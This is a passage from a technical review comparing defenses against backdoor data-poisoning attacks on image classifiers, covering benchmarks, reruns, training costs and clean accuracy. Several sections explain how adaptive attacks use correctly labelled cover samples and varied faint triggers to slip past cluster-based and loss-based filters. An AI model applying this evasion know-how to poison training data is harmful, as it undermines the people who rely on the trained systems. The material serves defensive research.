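| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Frequency | 100 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 80.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
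| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 64.9 | 81.9 | 99.9 | 93.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all BadNets | 91.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 92.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Blend | 100 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 26.8 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 94.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 32.9 | 81.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Frequency | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

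Each of the four earlier methods fails badly at least once, and the failures are hard to predict. ASD misses the Frequency attack on CIFAR-10 but stops it on CIFAR-100, while DBD does the opposite. On CIFAR-100, ABL stops Blend completely, but BadNets, the simplest attack, still has a 99.9 percent success rate.

Victim and Beneficiary failed against the all-to-all attack, where a network has to recognise both the trigger and the true class before it can predict the false label. This makes the backdoor slower to learn, which should weaken the Victim network, but it may not fully explain the failure, because ABL also needs the backdoor to be easy to learn and held the same attack to a 0.4 percent success rate. Victim and Beneficiary's other failure was against WaNet on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was only 17.2 percent, so the training probably went wrong altogether.

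On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, none of the methods in the table had an ASR above 9.7 percent under BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Frequency. Sabolić and colleagues did not run the Adap attacks on this subset.

### Triggered pictures with correct labels

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Adap attacks, which target filters that train an ordinary classifier on the poisoned data and look for a separate cluster of pictures in its features.

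The attacker adds the trigger to a group of pictures but gives only some of them the target label. The others, often called cover samples, keep their correct labels. Cover samples make up half of the triggered pictures in Adap-Blend and two-thirds in Adap-Patch. A network can't fit the data with the rule "trigger means airplane", because that rule mislabels every cover sample. The network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture, so the features of poisoned and clean pictures become more alike.

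Cover samples also weaken the backdoor. To make up for this, the attacker uses fainter or partial triggers in the training set, varied from picture to picture, and the full trigger at test time. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four cluster filters that Qi and colleagues tested, removed 96.4 percent of the poison in an ordinary Blend attack, 67.3 percent when the triggers varied but there were no cover samples, and 6.9 percent when the attack used both. The attack poisoned only 150 pictures, not counting the cover samples. Raising that number to 1,000 made it much easier to detect.

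The attack also undermines the assumption that networks learn poisoned pictures first. Suppose 250 dog pictures with the trigger are labeled "airplane" and another 250 keep the label "dog". If the network can't tell the two groups apart, its best prediction is 50 percent for each class, which gives each picture a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. In an ordinary attack, the loss of the 250 mislabeled dogs would soon fall almost to zero. Here it can fall below 0.69 only if the network memorises individual pictures, which takes much longer. ABL, which selects the samples with the lowest losses, then picks the wrong ones.

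None of this should affect DBD much, because it doesn't need the triggered pictures to form a cluster, and a triggered dog labeled "airplane" is still mislabeled. The cover samples should even help. Their labels are correct, so DBD will tend to treat them as reliable, which trains the network to classify a dog with a trigger as a dog. Tests in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* support this. The next table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures that each defense caught, at two poisoning rates.

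| Defense | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Adap-Blend, 5% | Adap-Blend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DBD | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| ASD | 100 | 12 | 39 | 33 |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 100 | 65 | 5 | 8 |

DBD and ASD also reject about half of the clean pictures, so a random choice would score about 50 in their rows. Under Adap-Blend, ASD did worse than a random choice, and only DBD stopped the attack.

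Yet in the VIBE benchmark, DBD's ASR under Adap-Blend was 99.9 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for an undefended network. ABL and ASD also made the attack stronger. One possible reason is that a defense can discard the labels of cover samples, which weaken the attack, while keeping the labels of the mislabeled pictures. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 76.5 percent with 150 cover samples and 89.0 percent with none. This could explain the rise, but not why DBD kept the wrong labels.

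### Two attacks at once, and very little poison

A real dataset might contain poison from more than one attacker. Sabolić and colleagues tested VIBE and DBD against a combination of BadNets and the label-consistent attack.

| Defense | ASR, BadNets | ASR, label-consistent | ASR, both | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| VIBE, simpler | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 93.8% |
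| VIBE, full | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 93.5% |

The gap is very large, but this pair of attacks suits VIBE, which corrects the BadNets labels and has a separate filter for clean-label poison. There are no results for ABL, ASD or Victim and Beneficiary on the combined dataset.

Sabolić and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate of BadNets from 20 percent down to 0.1 percent, or 50 pictures. They report that VIBE stayed robust while ABL, DBD, CBD and ASD got worse at low rates. The table of caught pictures supports this for ABL and ASD. At 0.3 percent, ASD caught only 12 percent of the patched pictures, so about 132 of the 150 kept their false labels.

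DBD, by contrast, caught every patched picture at 0.3 percent. It also remained effective at 0.1 percent in the 2024 test by Sabolić and colleagues, as expected from the arithmetic of the loss.

### Where the reruns disagree

The same researchers created the benchmark and the method that performs best on it. But they gave ABL an advantage by trying four settings for each attack and keeping the one with the lowest ASR, which no real defender could do. They used the published settings for the other earlier methods.

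However, some of the DBD results appear to be reused from the 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues. For BadNets, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10, both accuracy and ASR match that paper to one decimal place. If so, they were measured at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, half the rate used for the other methods.

Two other comparisons, both by Zhao and Wressnegger, used the same type of network on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5 percent of the data to test their coreset method, with five runs per attack, and 10 percent in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The cells give the ASR in percent.

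| Defense and attack | Sabolić and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger | *Two Sides of the Same Coin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, Blend | 1.6 | 35.0 | 6.6 |
| ABL, WaNet | 2.2 | 60.0 | 55.8 |
| ABL, Adap-Blend | 81.9 | 62.4 | – |
| DBD, BadNets | 1.0 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
| DBD, Blend | 1.7 | 7.3 | 99.9 |
| DBD, Adap-Blend | 99.9 | 6.1 | – |
| Victim and Beneficiary, Adap-Blend | 29.1 | 96.0 | – |

Chance explains some of the spread. ABL's attack success rate under Blend had a standard deviation of 38 points across the five runs, so keeping the best of four settings could easily produce a rate as low as 1.6 percent. Sabolić and colleagues averaged three runs and report a variance of at most 0.2 percent, which is surprisingly small for methods whose results vary this much.

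DBD's results also depend on the network. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, its ASR under Blend was 99.9 percent with ResNet-18 but 7.8 percent with a smaller network. With ResNet-18, DBD left about 2,900 of the 5,000 Blend pictures in its trusted half, more than a random choice would have. Even under BadNets it left about 730, whereas Huang and colleagues had counted 8 out of 2,500. Unless the two groups counted at different stages of training, the encoder or head in the rerun must have been much worse at exposing false labels.

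The reruns consistently show that DBD fails on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zhao and Wressnegger measured an ASR of at least 96 percent under all seven attacks they tried. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, DBD removed the labels from at most 4.1 percent of the dirty-label poisoned samples, although it removes half of all labels.

A weak head could produce this result without learning the trigger. If it can't distinguish many of the classes, its best guess is the overrepresented target label, as may have happened with logistic regression on CIFAR-100. The false labels then fit better than the true ones, and DBD selects the wrong half of the data as trustworthy. This can't fully explain the result, because DBD stopped three of the four attacks on CIFAR-100, where the target label is also far more common than any other.

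Each rerun comes from a paper that introduces a new defense and reports that it performs best, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of older methods. An older defense's success in these papers is therefore stronger evidence than its failure, since a poor setup can make any defense fail. In two rival papers, DBD stops Adap-Blend at poisoning rates of 0.3 and 5 percent. These rates are on either side of the 1 percent used in the VIBE benchmark, so the amount of poison is unlikely to explain the conflict, and the benchmark's 99.9 percent looks like the exception.

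VIBE's lead on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the Adap-Blend attack. Sabolić and colleagues report averages of 3.2 percent for VIBE and 16.0 for ABL, the best earlier method by that measure, and claim an improvement of more than 12 points. But their eight individual results for ABL, including the one for the label-consistent attack, average 12.2 percent, which reduces the lead to 9 points. Without Adap-Blend, the averages are 2.2 percent for ABL, 1.2 for DBD and 2.4 for the full version of VIBE. VIBE still has the higher clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 it is the only method in the table that never fails.

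Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who invented Victim and Beneficiary, also retested it in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They measured an average ASR of 9.9 percent on CIFAR-10 over ten attacks, whereas the ASR never exceeded 1.13 percent in the original paper. The ten attacks include Narcissus, so DBD and ASD now have at least one test against it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that every earlier defense they tried is ineffective or loses accuracy in some setting.

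### What the tests usually leave out

Testing more attacks doesn't help much if they resemble one another. Abad and colleagues found that most defense papers use one to five attacks, and that the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most tests use visible triggers and false labels. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks were hidden, and an attack hidden in one way may be obvious in another. Adap-Blend, for example, is hard to find in a network's features but fairly easy to see in the picture.

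A defense that stops a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found a defense that left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8 percent, much as ABL does on CIFAR-100. Results also varied by dataset. On ImageNet-1K, only one of the defenses they compared removed the backdoors and kept a useful accuracy. Their experiments included ABL but not DBD, ASD, Victim and Beneficiary, or VIBE.

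The VIBE paper is more thorough than most, with tests on clean-label attacks, a dataset of 1,000 classes and a trigger designed to defeat VIBE. But it omits the input-aware attack (IAB), which defeated DBD in the 2023 retest and again in both of Zhao and Wressnegger's comparisons, with ASRs of 83.2 and 99.8 percent. None of the four papers with reruns tested VIBE, so its low rates come only from its authors' experiments.

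## Costs in computation, accuracy and clean data

A defender seldom knows whether anyone has poisoned a dataset, and most datasets that go through a defense are probably clean. On a clean dataset, the defense has no backdoor to prevent, but it still takes computation and can reduce the classifier's accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger say a defense should preserve accuracy on clean data, work without a verified clean dataset and add little training time. They find that every earlier method either fails to meet at least one of these requirements or fails to stop the backdoor.

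### Why label-free pretraining is slow

SimCLR compares two altered views of every picture, so one pass through the data takes at least twice the computation of a supervised pass. It also needs many passes, because the encoder learns about classes only as a by-product of matching views. According to Huang and colleagues, SimCLR takes roughly four times as much computation as supervised training, training the head takes 60 percent as much, and MixMatch takes twice as much.

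These are probably costs per epoch, since ten epochs of training a small head can hardly take 60 percent as long as a full supervised run. On that reading, DBD on CIFAR-10 costs as much as

100 × 4 + 10 × 0.6 + 190 × 2 = 786

supervised epochs, or about four times an ordinary run of 200. With 1,000 epochs of pretraining instead of 100, it would cost about 22 times as much.

### Measured training times

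Gao and colleagues timed three defenses in 2023. The table gives seconds, with DBD's total split by stage in the last three columns.

| Dataset | ABL | ASD | DBD | Pretraining | Ranking labels | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 9,990 | 45,850 | 30,000 | 80 | 15,770 |
| GTSRB | 2,275 | 8,210 | 38,637 | 23,000 | 57 | 15,580 |
| ImageNet subset | 3,855 | 27,030 | 223,100 | 180,000 | 350 | 42,750 |

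DBD took 62 hours on the ImageNet subset, about eight times as long as ASD, but that run used 1,000 epochs of pretraining. Huang and colleagues use 100. If pretraining time grows in proportion to the number of epochs, using 100 would reduce DBD's total time to about 18,850 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 61,100 seconds on the ImageNet subset, roughly twice as long as ASD.

In these runs, an epoch of SimCLR pretraining on CIFAR-10 took 30 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for an epoch of MixMatch. Batch size may explain the difference, since SimCLR processes 512 images at a time and MixMatch only 64, which uses a graphics card less efficiently.

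ASD's time looks a little too low, probably because it leaves out most of the extra training in the meta-split stage. That stage needs an extra epoch of training before each new selection, yet its epochs took only one second longer than those of the previous stage. The difference was also one second on the ImageNet subset, where DBD took 35 seconds for an epoch that trained only the head.

ASD's split can also speed up DBD. Gao and colleagues switched to it after ten epochs of DBD's fine-tuning and needed 25 epochs instead of 190, with accuracy above 91 percent and an ASR below 4 percent. Combined with the shorter pretraining, this would cut DBD's time on CIFAR-10 to about 5,050 seconds, half of ASD's, but that estimate is an extrapolation.

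*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* compares the running times of several defenses on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 997 seconds. Among the defenses, ABL took 2,166 seconds, ASD 7,293 and DBD 26,971, which is 27 times as long as ordinary training. The paper's own method, CGD, took 1,154 seconds, including only 158 beyond ordinary training. That total excludes the far larger amount of computation needed to train CLIP, which others have already done.

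In 2025, Sabolić and colleagues timed VIBE and three earlier methods on a single graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory. DBD and VIBE also need pretraining, whose time is listed separately in the third row.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|
| ASD | 3.8 hours, 4.0 GB | 7.2 hours, 3.7 GB |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 2.7 hours, 1.8 GB | 51.5 hours, 7.6 GB |
| Label-free pretraining | 8.5 hours, 2.1 GB | 7.0 hours, 4.1 GB |
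| DBD, after pretraining | 5.4 hours, 2.7 GB | 7.7 hours, 4.8 GB |
| VIBE, after pretraining | 0.9 hours, 1.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 5.9 GB |

On CIFAR-100, DBD takes 13.9 hours in total and VIBE takes 9.4. Pretraining takes up nine-tenths of VIBE's time. Sabolić and colleagues describe VIBE's requirements as similar to those of earlier work. That is a fair description when VIBE is compared with DBD, but VIBE takes about two and a half times as long as ASD on the same dataset.

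VIBE can need a lot of memory when there are many classes, because its E-step uses a table with one row per image and one column per class. For ImageNet-1K, the table has 1.2 billion entries, which take up 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The E-step used 10.5 gigabytes on this dataset, about enough for two such tables. Each run of the E-step took 36.5 seconds, so the 30 runs added only 18 minutes to training.

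The 2026 coreset method of Zhao and Wressnegger avoids label-free pretraining, and they say its running time is close to that of ordinary training. A rough count supports this for CIFAR-10. Selecting the coreset takes 50 passes through the dataset and 40 more over the uncertain samples. The final network trains on about 55 percent of the pictures, which saves the equivalent of 90 epochs in a 200-epoch run. On Tiny-ImageNet the method kept 82 percent of the pictures, so a run of the same length would save only 36 epochs, and the defense would take noticeably more computation than ordinary training.

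Shen and colleagues, who introduced Bi-perspective Splitting Defense (BSD), argue that defenders without verified clean pictures have had to use complex feature extraction with excessive overhead. The timings for DBD and VIBE support this claim. CGD is an exception because it takes its features from a public model.

### When one encoder serves several tasks

Pretraining doesn't use labels, so a defender who wants several classifiers for the same pictures can pretrain once. A collection of street photographs might need one classifier for vehicle types and another for road conditions. If pretraining takes P hours, VIBE then takes V hours per task and ASD takes A hours per task, VIBE is cheaper overall once the number of tasks n satisfies

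P + nV < nA, or n > P / (A − V).

With the CIFAR-100 timings this gives 8.5 / 2.9, or about 2.9, so VIBE's total time drops below ASD's at the third task (11.2 hours against 11.4). On ImageNet-30 it does so at the second (11.6 hours against 14.4). DBD's total stays above ASD's however many tasks there are, because on both datasets its fine-tuning alone takes longer than all of ASD.

The calculation assumes that every task takes about as long as the timed one. Reuse also passes on any trigger the encoder has learned.

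### Accuracy when nobody has attacked

Sabolić and colleagues also ran the defenses on unpoisoned data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.0 | 74.9 | 95.9 |
| ABL | 85.2 | 70.5 | 94.4 |
| DBD | 91.6 | 66.2 | 89.9 |
| ASD | 93.3 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 94.5 | 65.4 | 94.5 |
| VIBE, simpler | 94.4 | 75.1 | 96.9 |
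| VIBE, full | 94.7 | 73.9 | 96.7 |

On ImageNet-30, DBD's accuracy is six points lower than the undefended network's, but its error rate is about two and a half times as high, at 10.1 percent compared with 4.1 percent.

DBD loses accuracy because it drops half the labels in any dataset, clean or not. On CIFAR-10 this still leaves an average of 2,500 labeled pictures per class, but on CIFAR-100 it leaves 250, and the network has to predict the missing labels from among 100 classes. The labels it keeps are also for pictures that are already easy for the network to classify, so most hard clean pictures lose theirs.

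ASD recovers more of those samples, which probably explains its smaller losses on the two CIFAR datasets. When Gao and colleagues left out the stage that finds them, accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 fell to about 80 percent. In their own test on clean CIFAR-10, ASD reached 93.8 percent accuracy, close to the 93.3 percent in the table.

The two groups' ImageNet results conflict. In the 2023 tests, ASD averaged 82.7 percent accuracy under attack on a 30-class subset and the undefended network averaged 80.0, so the defense seemed to improve accuracy. In the table, ASD is 5.9 points behind an undefended network that reaches 95.9 percent. The subsets may differ in difficulty, but how the undefended network was trained probably matters too. MixMatch includes strong augmentation, which can easily make up for lost labels when the baseline is weak.

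ABL is less accurate when trained on clean CIFAR-10 than on a copy poisoned with BadNets, where it reached 93.8 percent. The 500 pictures that ABL isolates from a clean dataset have correct labels, so the network unlearns correct links between pictures and labels.

Victim and Beneficiary shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy is 65.4 percent when trained on clean data, but 73 percent or more under three of the four attacks. Without a trigger to learn, the Victim network may become a decent classifier, and its corrections would then weaken correct labels. CGD might have the same problem, because its fixed cutoffs mark 10 to 20 percent of any dataset as triggered, even a clean one.

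VIBE keeps the given labels as evidence, so it loses little accuracy on clean data. On ImageNet-30 it makes about a fifth fewer errors than the undefended network. This is probably because pretraining gives the encoder useful features from every picture before any labels are used. Pretraining helps most when each class has few pictures, and ImageNet-30 has only about 1,300 per class.

The gain is therefore weak evidence about the defense itself. Someone who trusted the data could pretrain the same encoder, fine-tune it on all the labels and perhaps do even better. DBD's results show that pretraining does not always make up for missing labels. It can if the features are good enough, as DINOv2's were for DBD on CIFAR-10.

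### Which classes lose most

All these figures are averages over classes, and an average can hide a large loss in a few of them. If DBD's 3.4-point loss on CIFAR-10 came entirely from three hard classes, such as cats, dogs and birds, each would lose about 11 points.

The evidence about which classes lose the most is only indirect. DBD ranks the whole dataset together, so classes that are hard to recognise should lose more labels than easy ones. When Gao and colleagues had ASD select this way from the start, accuracy collapsed, and they blame the resulting imbalance between classes. CGD, the method in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, corrects for the same problem by repeating pictures from the classes its filter has reduced until the original proportions return.

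Selecting equally from each class would protect the hard classes, but it would also protect the attacker's target class. Zhao and Wressnegger avoid balanced selection for this reason. Gao and colleagues tried it in ASD's second stage, and the BadNets attack succeeded when they poisoned 20 percent of the data. A defender therefore has some reason to accept uneven accuracy across classes, but should measure the accuracy of each class before using the model.

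### Clean pictures, tuning and outside help

The methods also differ in what the defender must supply besides the dataset.

| Method | Verified clean pictures | Other needs |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | Tuning for each attack |
| DBD | None | A choice of how many labels to keep |
| ASD | Ten per class | Some tuning of the last split |
| VIBE | None | Roughly correct class sizes |
| BSD | None | The attacker's target label |
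| CGD | None | A public model that recognises the classes |

Someone has to check ten pictures per class, which is a small burden with ten classes but means 10,000 pictures for ImageNet-1K. Gao and colleagues tried using fewer per class on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | 10 pictures in all | 50 pictures | 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.6 / 0 | 91.4 / 4.8 | 93.4 / 1.2 |
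| Blend | 92.5 / 99.1 | 86.8 / 10.4 | 93.7 / 1.6 |
| WaNet | 85.9 / 99.7 | 92.7 / 6.2 | 93.1 / 1.7 |
| Label-consistent | 93.0 / 3.6 | 93.0 / 2.4 | 93.1 / 0.9 |

With one picture per class, the defense failed completely against two of the four attacks. The number of pictures seems to matter much more than which ones the defender picks. Over five random draws of 100 pictures, the attack success rate varied by less than one percentage point.

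The clean pictures can come from a different dataset. Gao and colleagues started ASD with 100 pictures from ImageNet. The first model was only about 52 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, but the finished one reached 92 to 93 percent, at most 1.2 points below the usual version. A defender could keep one small verified collection for use with several datasets, provided the pictures are similar enough.

ABL's short training time is misleading if the defender has to tune it. For each attack, Gao and colleagues tried six values of its loss threshold and reported the best result. Six full runs on CIFAR-10 would take 19,200 seconds, nearly twice as long as ASD, and a real defender couldn't tell which run was best. Even with the best of the six values chosen for each attack, ABL's average attack success rate on a set of face photographs was 50.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for DBD and 0.5 percent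 for ASD.

ASD's results also depend on its settings. When the meta-split trained its copy of the network for several epochs instead of one, the copy also learned the clean hard samples, and accuracy fell. Updating every layer of the copy let in more poisoned samples when the poisoning rate was only 1 percent. Gao and colleagues also changed the copy's learning rate for a different network and for the face photographs, so a defender with new data may have to adjust it too.

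CGD relies on a public model, CLIP, instead of clean pictures. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* reports an ASR of 0.1 percent even when CLIP contained a BadNets backdoor with the same trigger and target class as the dataset's, because the network trained on the poisoned data still revealed the trigger. A trigger that this network learned slowly would be a harder test. Two other public models, SigLIP and ImageBind, could also replace CLIP, with average ASRs of 2.3 and 1.5 percent respectively.
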